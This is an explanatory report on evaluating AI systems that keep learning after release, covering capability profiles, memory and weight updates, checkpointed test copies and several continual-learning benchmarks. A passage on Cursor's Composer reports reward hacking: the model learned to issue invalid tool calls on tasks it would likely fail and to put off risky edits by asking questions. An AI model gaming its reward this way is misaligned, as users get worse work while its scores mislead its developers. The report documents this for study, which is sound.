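# Measuring the capability profiles of AI systems that learn while in use

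## What a capability profile is, and why learning in use unsettles it

A capability profile lists an AI system's scores for different kinds of task or ability separately, instead of averaging them into one number. Evaluators usually build it from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to compare systems. They normally test a frozen model, which is a neural network whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) no longer change. The model starts each task in the same state, so nothing it did on one task can affect how well it does on the next.

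Many products now change with use. Some keep notes from one session to the next or edit their own instructions, and at least one company has retrained a model on its users' reactions several times a day. Such a product is an adapting system, meaning that its later behaviour depends on what it encountered in earlier tasks after release. Its state is everything it carries from one task to the next. Its capability profile can change between two tests, and the first test may cause the change.

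### One average, many profiles

Two systems with the same average can be good at quite different things. The percentages below are invented.

| Kind of task | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 72 | 95 |
| Mathematics | 68 | 90 |
| Reading long documents | 71 | 60 |
| Planning | 69 | 35 |
| **Average** | **70** | **70** |

Someone who needs a planner should avoid System B, but the bottom row does not show this. Even within one row, an average is little help in predicting performance on single tasks. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored 79.8% on problems from a well-known American mathematics competition. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that this score does not help predict which problems the model will solve, even when one is known to be very easy and another very hard.

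People call a profile "jagged" when it combines strong results with failures that are surprising given those strengths. A note in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) traces the phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. A related phrase, the "jagged technological frontier", comes from a 2023 field experiment with management consultants. In that experiment, according to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), AI substantially improved performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar.

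Jaggedness covers unevenness between abilities, as in System B, and unevenness within a single ability. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* is mainly about the second kind. It describes "pockets" of competence and "holes" of error, where a small change of phrasing or formatting can flip the result. A profile with broad rows averages over these holes, so it can look smooth even when competence is uneven. Other kinds of unevenness depend on how the evaluator runs the system. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists cases where larger models do worse on certain benchmarks and where accuracy falls as a model spends more computation on reasoning.

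Researchers mostly don't know why large models' competence is jagged, because they rarely know which intermediate results a task requires. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* avoids this problem by using an artificial task made of two known layers. A network that learned the second layer acquired only a jagged version of the first, which explained some but not all of its failures on the second.

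### Scoring abilities instead of listing benchmarks

Many charts labelled "capabilities" plot average accuracy per benchmark. Such a chart changes when the test items get harder, even if the model stays the same. Zhou and colleagues built ADeLe (short for annotated demand levels) to avoid this by placing tasks and systems on the same 18 scales.

Each scale has a written rubric that runs from 0, where a task makes no demand of that kind, to 5 and above. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning or modelling other people's minds, and five cover branches of knowledge. The remaining two cover other sources of difficulty, namely how unlikely the item is to have already appeared in textbooks, tests or on the internet, and how long a competent person would need for it. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On a sample,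 its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the ratings that five people agreed on.

To score a system on one scale, Zhou and colleagues drop every item that makes a higher demand on some other scale. They work out the share of the remaining items that the system solves at each demand level, and fit an S-shaped logistic curve, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

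where d is the demand level of the item and k sets how steeply success falls as demand rises. The ability score is a, the demand level at which the system succeeds half the time. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct gets 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences, with an average accuracy of 62% on the roughly 3,800 items that count. If somebody repeated the 699 hardest of those items 500 times, the average would drop below 40%, while the ability score would stay at 4.3.

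Because tasks and systems are rated on the same scales, a profile can also explain why a system fails a task. For example, a system with four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 will probably fail a task that demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is at level 2 and the task needs level 4.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) published the current version in *Nature* under the same title. Microsoft's web summary of it, *ADeLe*, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o will succeed on unfamiliar tasks. That figure is hard to interpret without a base rate, because always predicting success would be 80% accurate for a model that solves 80% of items. The comparison with rival predictors in the 2025 version is more persuasive. The demand levels did better than methods based on text embeddings or fine-tuning, especially on benchmarks the predictor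 had not seen.

The method can misattribute failures when a system's abilities are very uneven. For example, an item might demand level 4 in logic and level 3 in spatial reasoning. A system at level 5 in logic and level 1 in spatial reasoning will probably fail it for lack of spatial reasoning, but the item counts as a failure in logic. Version 1.0 of the battery is also text-only and has no tasks in which an agent acts over many steps.

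Zhou and colleagues would not call a plain benchmark percentage a capability, because it doesn't account for difficulty. This report uses "profile" more loosely, to mean any set of scores separated by kind of task or ability. The looser definition is more practical for adapting systems because benchmarks that measure learning mostly report rewards or success rates. Neither definition solves the problem of a system that changes during the test. An ADeLe score holds steady when the mix of test items changes, but an adapting system may itself have changed by the time it reaches item 16,000.

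### Where a system stores what it learns

In the talk *Beyond Static Intelligence*, Asawa (2026) names three places where a language-model system can keep what it learns: its context, an external memory, and its weights. The talk is about Continual Learning Bench, a benchmark that Asawa and colleagues released in June 2026.

**Retained context.** The context is the text available to a model while it works. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, its Claude models keep each message and reply in the context window as a conversation goes on, up to 1 million tokens (word fragments) depending on the model. A correction in the third exchange can therefore affect the answer in the tenth. When a long conversation nears the limit in the paid consumer product with code execution switched on, Claude summarises the earlier messages to make room, according to Anthropic's help pages. It then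 continues from the summary, and any detail left out of it no longer affects its answers.

**External memory and an edited harness.** The harness is everything around the model: instructions, memory, tools and control code. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts each session with an empty context, then loads instruction files and "auto memory" into it. Users write the instructions or ask Claude to extend them. Auto memory consists of notes that the model writes for itself about the user's corrections and preferences, the state of the project and where to find things. It is on by default in local sessions. Every new conversation loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the memory index, whichever comes first, and the model opens more detailed files when it needs them.

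A system of this kind can change even while nobody is using it. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reads past sessions, looks for recurring mistakes and useful routines, and reorganises the agents' memory. Developers can let it update the memory automatically or review the changes first. The announcement reports that completion rates rose about sixfold in tests run by Harvey, a customer in legal work. It gives no starting rate and does not specify whether the tests used tasks the agents had already encountered.

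Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has used data from live use to update the weights of its Composer model. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (RL is reinforcement learning, or training by reward). Cursor serves a version of the model to users and collects billions of tokens from their interactions. It turns the users' reactions into reward signals, adjusts all the weights, tests the result for regressions, and releases the new version if the tests look good. One round takes about five hours. In live comparisons for Composer 1.5, the model's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

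The same loop also produced two unwanted behaviors in Composer. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model had issued an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command). Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, since a discarded example brought no penalty. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because the reward did not penalize it for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues caught both behaviors and changed the reward. In each case, the reward had risen without a matching improvement in the model's ability to program.

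The three places can work together in one product. In their survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025) mainly distinguish between changing the model itself and changing what surrounds a frozen model. Changing the model takes far more computation and risks damaging its existing abilities. Changes to the surroundings are easier to undo, but the frozen model's abilities limit what they can achieve.

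### Three assumptions that learning breaks

The EU's AI Act already accounts for systems like these, defining an AI system as one that, among other things, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" (Zhou and colleagues reproduce the definition in their glossary). Ordinary testing accommodates them less well, because it relies on three assumptions that are safe only for a frozen model.

One assumption that learning in use unsettles is that a single score describes the system. Asawa's example is an agent that answers questions about an unfamiliar company database. On the first question, it has to find out which tables exist and how they connect. By the tenth, it should need fewer exploratory queries, provided that it has kept what it found. If the company then migrates the database and columns are removed or renamed, queries based on the agent's old notes fail. The agent has one score at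 the start, a better one later and perhaps a worse one after the migration, and each is correct for the time it was measured. Adding up the scores does not help much either, because a system that starts strong and learns nothing can collect more reward than one that starts weak and improves. To tell the two apart, an evaluator has to compare each system with a copy of itself that cannot learn.

Testing is also supposed to leave the system unchanged. With Claude Code's auto memory on, a test session can leave notes that the next session in the same project will load. A second run of the same benchmark then measures a system that has seen the questions, or at least has notes about them. The evaluator can switch the memory off, but would then be testing something other than what most users run. Outside updates can also change the system during a test. At one new version every five hours, a test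 that takes a full day could span four or five versions of Composer.

The last assumption is that all copies are alike. Claude Code keeps a separate auto memory for each project and does not share it across machines, so two developers who install the same release on Monday may have noticeably different systems by Friday. Cursor instead updates the model's weights, pooling the reactions of many users into one new version, so the copies change together. That may not last, since Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. A profile of an adapting system therefore applies to one state with a particular history, which a product name and release number are not enough to identify.

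### Plasticity, stability, forgetting and transfer

The terms for such changes come from continual learning, a long-standing field that studies neural networks that learn tasks one after another. In a common experiment, as Asawa describes it, researchers train a network on several kinds of task in turn and check whether it can learn each new kind without forgetting the earlier ones. Much of this research concerned "catastrophic forgetting", in which new training wipes out old skills.

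Plasticity is how much a system improves on the tasks it is currently learning. Stability is how well it retains its performance on other tasks as it learns, and forgetting is the performance it loses on them. Papers calculate these quantities differently, so a plasticity or stability score means little without its formula.

Stability and plasticity pull against each other. A system that adjusts to every new observation may overwrite something useful, while one that protects what it has learned may ignore evidence that things have changed. Asawa reports a failure of each kind from Continual Learning Bench. An agent forecasting sales concluded from feedback that one forecast was too high, so it lowered the next. It then concluded from feedback that the new forecast was too low, and returned to its original mistake instead of settling somewhere in between. This was a failure of stability, because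 the agent lost the first lesson. Another agent, working on medical cohort studies, had the relevant definitions in its notepad but wrongly dismissed them as belonging to a different study. This was a failure of plasticity, because the agent had the storage it needed but still failed to learn.

Forgetting is best known as a problem with weights, but it also happens in the other two places. A summary can omit an important detail, and a Claude Code session starts with only the part of the memory index that fits within the size limit.

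Transfer is the effect of learning on one set of tasks on performance in another. It can be positive or negative, and it does not arise just because tasks come in a sequence. Asawa's counterexample is a series of competition mathematics problems. Solving the third gives no particular reason to expect success on the fourth, because nobody designed the problems to share anything a solver could learn from them.

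What a rising score means also depends on how far the learning transfers. Suppose System B, the weak planner in the table, practises planning tasks for a month and raises its planning score from 35 to 75. Its average is now 80 and its profile looks much more even. If it also improves on held-out planning tasks, which it never learned from, the gain is general and System B has become a better planner. If it improves only on the practised tasks and close copies of them, the gain is local, and System B is still weak at planning despite its more even profile.

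## Setting up the test: the system, its saved state and the sequence of tasks

To find out whether a month of practice made System B a better planner, an evaluator has to test it before and after the practice without letting it learn from the tests. The evaluator also needs to know what the practice tasks have in common, because a lesson from one task affects the scores only if it is useful in a later one.

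### Declaring what is under test

A score for an adapting system applies to a particular combination of model, harness and memory system. *SCLATE* (2026) describes a platform that runs agents through simulated days or weeks of work. Its experiments covered ten models and three harnesses (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Hermes), with either the harness's own memory or one of three external memory systems. The models differed widely in how they used the same harness and memory, so a memory system that helps one model may help another only a little.

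An evaluator starts by recording the exact model version, the harness with its instructions and tools, and the memory system with its size limits. The evaluator also records settings that affect what the model retains, such as when the harness summarises a long conversation, and the budget for each task in attempts, tokens, time or money. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), every task is a small machine-learning project in which an agent forms hypotheses, edits and runs code, and chooses one of its solutions, all within a fixed budget. The agent therefore can't do better on its tenth project just by working longer on it. Rereading notes in memory uses tokens, so the evaluator should state whether those tokens count towards the budget.

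The list also has to cover what may change. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, has a compact notation for this:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the model's weights, s is what the harness retains, e is the experience available for learning (including any feedback), and U is the procedure that turns experience into an update. Together, θ and s make up the system's state. If the weights are frozen, only s changes.

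Evaluators can easily draw the line between the system and its environment in the wrong place. Under the Exam's definitions, a record in an application belongs to the environment, while a summary of that record in the model's context belongs to the agent. But an agent can also write a lesson into a project file and read it a week later. The file then works as memory, and it remains when the official memory feature is switched off. The Exam keeps application records for the five levels of one task and resets them before the next, while the agent's memories and skills persist throughout. Other tests can draw the line elsewhere, as long as the evaluator states which files and databases persist between tasks.

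### Save, copy and freeze

The evaluator then alternates between letting the system learn and testing a copy of it:

1. Record the starting state: the model version or weights, the instruction files, the contents of the memory, the settings and the files in the workspace.
2. Copy that state, switch off writing to memory in the copy, and run the test tasks on it. The scores are the starting profile.
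3. Delete the copy. Let the original work through the first part of the task stream with learning switched on.
4. Pause the original and save a checkpoint.
5. Test a copy of the checkpoint in the same way. Start every test task from the same saved state, so that nothing from one test task reaches the next.
6. Delete that copy and everything it wrote, and let the original continue from where it paused. Repeat from step 4 after each further part of the stream.

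The copy must still be able to read its memory. If the evaluator switches off reading as well, the test measures the system without what it has learned, which is useful as a comparison but a different test. The copy can keep working notes during a task, as long as they are erased when the task ends.

Many experiments start with an empty memory, but a product that somebody has used for months already has saved notes. Those notes may contain the easiest lessons, or even some of the test tasks, so a gain measured from an empty start can be larger than the gain an established user would see.

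Step 5 uses a copy because the live system would learn from the test, even if the correct answers were hidden. *AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that never see a correct answer. After each task, the agent reviews what it did, looks at outcomes such as whether its code ran, and stores what it concludes. Such an agent would learn from a test even if nobody marked it. What it learned might be wrong, and the test would then make the system worse.

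Testing the live system also changes its history. A system that has been tested five times has done more tasks than one tested once, so the two are no longer comparable, even if no question was repeated. And if the held-out planning tasks are run on the live system, it can learn from them, so they are no longer held out.

The main drawback of testing copies is the number of extra tasks to run. Suppose a stream has 100 tasks and the test set has 40. Testing at the start and after every 20 tasks means six rounds, or 240 test tasks on top of the 100 in the stream. Many benchmarks avoid this by scoring each task in the stream as the system does it, before the system learns from it. Every task is then new to the system when it is scored, and the evaluator needs no copies. But this gives a poor capability profile, because the system is in a different state for each task. If the coding tasks come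 early and the planning tasks late, the system has more experience when its planning is scored than when its coding is. A checkpoint lets the evaluator measure every row of the profile with the system in the same state.

Copying the memory is simple when it consists of files on the evaluator's own machine. If it is stored on a company's servers, the evaluator may be unable to export it. The evaluator can then open several fresh accounts, give each the same stream of tasks, stop them at different points, and test each one before abandoning it. These accounts are not exact copies, because a model's answers vary from run to run, so the evaluator needs several accounts for each stopping point.

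Scheduled processes that reorganise the memory, such as Anthropic's "dreaming", are another complication, because a checkpoint taken just before a reorganisation may behave differently from one taken just after. *SCLATE* handles this by putting the benchmark's events and the agent's own events on one simulated clock. Without such a clock, the evaluator can at least record when the last reorganisation happened and prevent another from starting in the test copy.

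### When the weights change

For a system that learns by changing its weights, the checkpoint has to include the weights. To resume the original exactly, the evaluator also needs a record of which data the system has already used and the internal state of the training algorithm, which typically includes running averages of recent updates. Switching off writing means stopping all weight updates in the copy.

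Stopping updates during a test is not always the right choice, because some systems rely on them to solve the task. In test-time training, which the *Continual Learning Exam* lists among related techniques, the model builds a small learning exercise from the input it has just received and adjusts its weights or memory before answering. For such a system, it makes more sense to allow updates within each test task and restore the checkpoint before the next one.

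Deleting the copy may not be enough either. Cursor trains Composer on its users' sessions, so an exam can enter the next round of training even after the evaluator has deleted their own records, unless the company filters it out. Outside evaluators cannot freeze a model like Composer. They can only record the time and version of each test and hope to finish before the next release.

Changed weights can also affect abilities that the stream never exercised, so the test needs tasks that measure those abilities too. The same precaution makes sense for systems that only keep notes. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) reports on agents that repaired code from several recurring families of tasks and stored useful instructions as they worked. Across 27 pairs of streams in random order, agents that stored and retrieved instructions separately for each family scored an average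 of 0.063 higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) than agents with one shared memory, and 0.055 higher than agents that never updated their memory. The shared memory was therefore slightly worse on average than no updating at all, because instructions from one family interfered with tasks from another.

### Chaining existing benchmark items

The easiest way to make a task stream is to present the items of an existing benchmark in sequence. When Wu, Tam and colleagues introduced *StreamBench* in 2024, most benchmarks tested only what an agent could do at the start. StreamBench instead gave agents a sequence of inputs with feedback and measured whether they improved. In *Evo-Memory*, Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025) objected that StreamBench mainly tests whether an agent retains facts, and hardly tests whether it reuses reasoning or whole ways of working.

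Evo-Memory turns ten existing datasets into streams of tasks. The datasets range from graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics to simulated household chores. For each task, the agent searches its memory, produces an answer, learns whether the answer was correct and then stores the experience.

The formal description of Evo-Memory assumes that earlier tasks supply information or strategies that later tasks need. Some of the datasets fit this assumption much better than others, and the results differ accordingly. The household tasks repeat a few patterns, such as finding an object, heating it and putting it somewhere, whereas problems from mathematics competitions don't repeat in this way. ReMem, one of the memory designs that Wei and colleagues propose, lets the agent prune and reorganise its notes while it works. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it succeeded on 92% of the household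 tasks, compared with 50% for an agent that simply kept its history. On the 2025 problems from an American mathematics competition, it solved 13%, the same as the plain baseline.

Wei and colleagues also measured directly how similar the tasks within each dataset are. They represented each task as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, and calculated how tightly each dataset's tasks cluster. ReMem tended to gain more over the history baseline on datasets with tighter clusters, with a correlation of 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.56 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With so few datasets these correlations are rough, but they suggest that a memory design's average over such a collection depends a good deal on which datasets are included.

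Some existing material has a natural order. *SWE-Bench-CL* (2025) arranges real software problems into sequences, each drawn from one code repository. An agent that has fixed three bugs in a repository knows its layout when it starts the fourth. This is closer to how programmers work, but nobody controls how much each bug has in common with earlier ones.

### AgentCL: streams with reusable solutions

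The idea of controlling how tasks relate is older than language-model agents. *Efficient Continual Learning with Modular Networks and Task-Driven Priors* (2020) criticised the benchmarks of its time for being built to detect forgetting, with too few tasks and no control over their relatedness. It proposed several short streams for neural networks, each made for one purpose. In one of them the network learns five tasks and then a variant of the first:

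(t₁, t₂, t₃, t₄, t₅, t₁′)

In one version of the stream, t₁′ differs from t₁ in its inputs, and in another, in its outputs. The evaluator knows which earlier task was useful, so if the network learns t₁′ better than it would have from scratch, it has probably used what it learned from t₁. Another stream contains only unrelated tasks, and tests whether the network can still learn something new at the end and whether its earlier learning interferes.

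*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) applies the same thinking to language agents. It compares "compositional" streams, designed so that later tasks can reuse partial solutions, evidence or workflows from earlier ones, with "naive" streams, where such reuse isn't guaranteed to be possible. The tasks cover coding, deep research, and language understanding and reasoning. The model's weights stay fixed, so the agents can learn only through memory.

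The benchmark measures agents on a first pass through the stream, on a second pass, and then on held-out tasks. The scores below are for the first pass through the coding streams and come from a page on the results website Wizwand, *Code Generation on CodeEval-Pro BigCodeBench-Lite-Pro and HumanEval-Pro (1st Pass)*. ReAct is a standard agent without long-term memory, and the other seven rows are memory designs.

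| Agent | Compositional stream (%) | Naive stream (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MemProbe | 66.7 | 43.1 |
| ExpRAG | 62.5 | 39.6 |
| ReMem | 58.3 | 41.7 |
| DC-RS | 48.6 | 35.4 |
| LangMem | 44.4 | 39.6 |
| Mem0 | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| AWM | 39.6 | 44.5 |
| ReAct (no memory) | 44.8 | 44.8 |

The best and worst memory designs differ by 27 points on the compositional stream and by 9 points on the naive stream, where all seven designs score below the agent with no memory. AWM ranks first among the memory designs on the naive stream and last on the compositional one.

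The naive stream separates the designs poorly because no later task can use what an agent has stored. At best, the stored notes don't distract the agent, so the stream mostly ranks designs by how little harm they cause. That ranking is useful, but somebody who chose a memory system from the right-hand column would pick AWM, and would lose 27 points whenever later tasks did build on earlier ones.

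ReAct, an agent without memory, scores 44.8% on both coding streams, so the higher scores on the left are unlikely to come from easier tasks. For deep research, the best first-pass accuracy was 90% on the compositional stream and 55% on the naive one, according to Wizwand's *SOTA Complex Task Solving benchmarks and papers with code*. Without no-memory scores for both of these streams, we can't tell how much of that difference is due to reuse.

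Second-pass results need even more caution, because the agent has met every task before. Wizwand's *Agent Task Performance on AgentBoard ScienceWorld Naive Stream* covers simulated science experiments. There, ExpRAG, which retrieves similar past tasks and shows them to the model, succeeded on 58.9% of tasks the first time and 67.8% the second time. ReAct, which has no memory, scored 64.4% both times. ExpRAG may have overtaken it simply by looking up its own earlier attempts, a local gain that a held-out set is meant to detect. Shu and colleagues report that memory often brought limited gains on held-out tasks, as it did on naive streams, and sometimes did harm.

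Compositional streams are biased too, in favor of systems that reuse earlier solutions. Shu and colleagues' MemProbe beats ReAct by 22 points in a setting where they made sure earlier work would be useful. This is good evidence that MemProbe can reuse a solution when one exists. How much it would help in an office depends on how often the work there repeats, which a benchmark can't measure.

The reusable structure must also be new to the model. Otherwise, a strong model could do well from the first task without learning anything. The six domains in *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) avoid this problem with hidden, task-specific structure that a model could not have learned in training.

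### AgentStream: mixed work without correct answers

People who use an assistant at work rarely give it one kind of task at a time, and rarely mark its answers. Yan and colleagues built AgentStream to study both conditions. They took 50 tasks from each of six benchmarks, covering app automation, function calling, web research, expert questions, software repair and customer support. They then arranged the same 300 tasks in three ways:

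- In the Isolated scenario, each benchmark gets its own agent with its own memory, so nothing carries over between kinds of work.
- In the Sequential scenario, a single agent works through the six benchmarks in a fixed order and keeps its memory throughout.
- In the Interleaved scenario, a single agent receives all 300 tasks shuffled together, with no marker of where one kind of work ends and another begins.

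Yan and colleagues ran five learning methods on three models, and repeated each combination with three task orders. Learning did not always help. It was most reliable in the Isolated scenario, and generally worked better in Interleaved than in Sequential, even though Interleaved mixes the work more. Learning made the weakest model worse overall, while the middle model gained more than the strongest.

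The choice of scenario can change how well a method appears to work. GPT-5.4 averaged 45.8% without learning. With ACE, which keeps adding strategies to the agent's instructions, it averaged 47.1% in Isolated but only 42.4% in Interleaved. With A-Mem, which stores linked notes and retrieves the relevant ones, the average rose from 47.7% in Isolated to 50.4% in Interleaved. A plausible reason is that ACE's growing instructions apply to every task, including tasks they were never meant for, while A-Mem doesn't have to retrieve notes about customer support when the task is to repair software.

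The profile can also change a lot while the average stays almost the same. In the Sequential scenario, GPT-5.4 with a method called ReasoningBank averaged 44.4%, barely below its average without learning. But its accuracy on the expert questions rose from 2.0% to 14.7%, and its success in customer support fell from 50% to 36%. Support scores varied a lot between runs, so the fall may be partly due to chance.

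One comparison in AgentStream shows how much its scores vary by chance. App automation comes first in the Sequential order, so for those 50 tasks the Sequential and Isolated agents both start with an empty memory and get the same tasks in the same order. Any difference between their scores must be due to chance. For GPT-5.4, these differences range from 0.2 to 2.3 points across the five methods, even after averaging over three runs, so differences of a point or two elsewhere in the results are weak evidence.

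Learning without correct answers also makes failure harder to interpret. In Evo-Memory, the agent is told whether it succeeded, and this feedback matters. When Wei and colleagues stored failed attempts in memory alongside successful ones, ExpRAG's success rate on the household tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash was 25%, compared with 59% in the main experiment. The difference was much smaller for ReMem, which removes unhelpful notes from its memory: 57% compared with 66%. An agent in AgentStream has to judge its own work, and if it mistakes a failure for a success, it may store the wrong method as a good example. A flat score could then mean that the agent can't learn, or that it learned from attempts it had misjudged.

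### The Continual Learning Exam: ladders of five levels

The *Continual Learning Exam* has the most explicit progression of these benchmarks. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 job roles. Each task is a sequence of five assignments, called levels, and the agent must pass each level to unlock the next.

In one ladder, a chip company uses an old version of an open-source processor design. At level 1, the agent compares the old version with the latest one and lists the bug fixes that affect the company. At level 2, it uses that list to explain why a counter gives wrong readings. At level 3, it adapts a fix to the old design, and at level 4, it prepares a security review. At level 5, it writes a notice to customers about the faults in chips already sold, which requires it to rerun tests from levels 2 and 4.

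A separate AI evaluator checks every submission against a rubric written by people. In the stricter setting, the agent has one submission per level. In the other, an agent that fails its first submission gets a hint naming the category of the problem and may revise and resubmit once. If it still fails, the ladder ends and all higher levels count as failures. The agent keeps its memories and skills from one ladder to the next, but its weights stay fixed.

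Claude Code with Opus 5 did best of the 17 combinations of harness and model. It cleared 47.7% of the 600 levels, and all five levels in 23.3% of the tasks. GPT-5.6-Sol under Codex cleared 33.2% of levels. The median benefit of the hint and the second submission across all combinations was 5.3 percentage points.

These numbers can't separate learning from starting skill. Imagine an agent that learns nothing and passes any level it reaches with the same probability p. The share of levels it clears would be

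(p + p² + p³ + p⁴ + p⁵) / 5

and it would finish whole ladders with probability p⁵. With p = 0.76, it would clear 47.3% of levels and finish 25.4% of ladders, which is very close to the best system's result. This does not prove that Opus 5 learned nothing. The levels get harder as the ladder goes up, so an agent may need to learn just to keep passing at a steady rate. But the same two figures could come from a skilled system that forgets everything or from a weaker one that learns quickly.

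The 5.3-point benefit has a similar problem. A second submission gives the agent another chance as well as a hint, and some agents would pass on a second try without the hint. To measure how much of the benefit comes from the hint, an evaluator would need a third condition with two submissions and no hint.

The grading can also hide learning. The rubrics contain about 27 criteria per level, and a submission passes only if it meets all of them. An agent that meets 15 criteria at first and 25 later, on comparable work, has learned something but fails both times.

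An evaluator could use the Exam to isolate learning, because an agent can start partway up a ladder with files the designers prepared by hand, in place of those it would have produced on the way. One agent could reach level 4 by passing levels 1 to 3, while a copy with an empty memory starts at level 4. If the first agent does better at that level, its experience probably helped. Both agents should get the same files, since the prepared ones may be better than the agent's own. The comparison should also cover only ladders on which the first agent reached level 4, since those are likely to be the easier ones.

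*EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) includes a comparison of this kind in its main results, for agents that act in simulated physical environments. Agents attempt each of 100 advanced tasks both without preparation and after completing two related basic tasks. The advanced task is the same both times, so any difference in results beyond chance shows how much the basic tasks helped.

### Feedback, relatedness, drift and length

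A stream for a particular product should at least roughly copy the conditions in which people use that product. *MetaClaw* (2026) simulates an office. Part of its benchmark has 346 questions spread over 30 workdays, and the agent learns how it did on each question before it starts the next. The rules of the workplace change over time through user feedback, so some of what the agent has learned goes out of date. This change, called drift, tests whether the system gives up a lesson that used to be right, which a stable stream can't test. The database migration in Continual Learning Bench has the same purpose.

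If a stream has drift, the evaluator needs enough tasks before and after the change to distinguish a system that recovers within three questions from one that never recovers.

The length of the task sequence matters because some kinds of learning take time to show. According to the survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), better performance on one task does not establish that a system retains what it learned after a delay and other work, revises it when the world changes, or transfers it. To check retention, the evaluator has to return to an earlier kind of task after a long stretch of other tasks. *ContinualSkillBench* has 100 linked subtasks in each of five domains, arranged so that both the difficulty and the chances to reuse skills increase. When difficulty rises like this, an agent's raw scores can fall even if it is learning well, so the evaluator has to compare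 it with an agent that does the same subtasks without experience from earlier ones.

The table assumes that the evaluator compares each system with a copy that cannot learn.

| Choice | Setting | What the result lets one conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | The system learns whether each answer was correct | Whether it can learn when somebody checks its work |
| Feedback | It gets a hint and another try at the same task | Whether it can correct its work; only later tasks show whether it kept the lesson |
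| Feedback | It sees only outcomes and its own judgement | Whether it can learn unaided; a flat score may reflect poor self-marking |
| Relatedness | Tasks have little in common | Whether its memory does harm; very little about how well it learns |
| Relatedness | Earlier solutions are deliberately reusable | Whether it can reuse relevant work; not how often real work is like that |
| Relatedness | Several kinds of work, mixed together | Whether it can find the relevant experience and ignore the rest |
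| Drift | The rules stay the same | Whether it accumulates knowledge in a stable setting |
| Drift | The rules change partway | Whether it revises old lessons, and how quickly |
| Length | A few tasks | Whether it picks up early, easy lessons |
| Length | Many tasks, with returns to earlier kinds | Whether it keeps improving and retains what it learned |

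## Scoring learning as gain over a copy that cannot learn

Continual Learning Bench measures learning by running a system through the same tasks twice. In the stateful run, the system keeps whatever it picks up from earlier tasks. In the stateless run, the evaluator resets it before every task. The gain is the stateful score minus the stateless score. The subtraction removes much of the effect of starting skill, but the gain still depends on the choice of tasks, how well the reset copy happens to do, and what resources each copy may use.

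The benchmark has 301 tasks in six streams. Its documentation uses "task" for a stream and "instance" for each item in it, but this report continues to use "task" for a single item.

### What a stream needs

Asawa and colleagues admit a stream only if it meets three criteria:

- **Headroom.** Every system should start well below the maximum score. What it has to learn must be specific to the stream, so that no model could have learned it in training.
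- **Shared hidden structure.** The tasks must have something in common that helps with later ones, such as the layout of a codebase. Nobody tells the system what it is.
- **Usable feedback.** Earlier tasks must produce information that a system can learn from, such as error messages, failed tests or correct answers.

| Stream | Tasks | What a system can learn | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
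| Database questions | 40 | Table layout and data formats | Correct answers after few queries |
| Code repair | 19 | Layout and test routines of two repositories | Working fixes in few steps |
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Which transmitters exist, including silent ones | Reporting the right frequencies as occupied |
| Disease studies | 20 | Which traits predict survival across studies | Better estimates than the study's overall average |
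| Poker | 120 | The habits of three fixed opponents | Profit per hand |
| Sales forecasting | 12 | Growth rates by product and location | Small forecast errors |

The disease stream only loosely meets the third criterion, because the system never sees its score there and can improve only by comparing the studies with one another.

Two or three experts in the field reviewed each stream and judged whether experience should help. Measurements of how well people learn these tasks would be stronger evidence. According to the leaderboard page for *Continual Learning Bench*, work on human baselines is under way for some streams.

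### Forty questions about an unfamiliar database

The database stream uses data on 50,000 Amazon products from each of three categories, spread over ten tables. Asawa and colleagues deliberately made the database hard to read. They shortened column names ("price" became "prc"), stored electronics prices in cents and all others in dollars, and added decoys, such as an outdated average rating.

The system answers 40 questions in plain English. For each one, it may run up to 15 exploratory queries before it commits to an answer. If it uses q queries, its reward is

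r = 1 − q/15 for a correct answer, and r = 0 for a wrong one.

One of the questions is how many verified purchases are in the electronics data. A system that can already identify the right table and column needs one query and scores 0.93, while one that has to find them first might need three and score 0.80.

After question 20, the database migrates. A new column holds updated electronics prices, but the old price column stays in place, so a query based on old notes can run without error and return a wrong answer. Other changes are easier to notice, such as one table getting a "legacy" suffix and a new table replacing it. In an August 2026 talk on *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa explained that the system receives notice of the migration. It still has to work out which of its old facts are still true, and feedback on its wrong answers gives it a chance to do so.

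### From gain per task to normalised gain

For each task t, the gain is

g(t) = stateful reward on t − stateless reward on t

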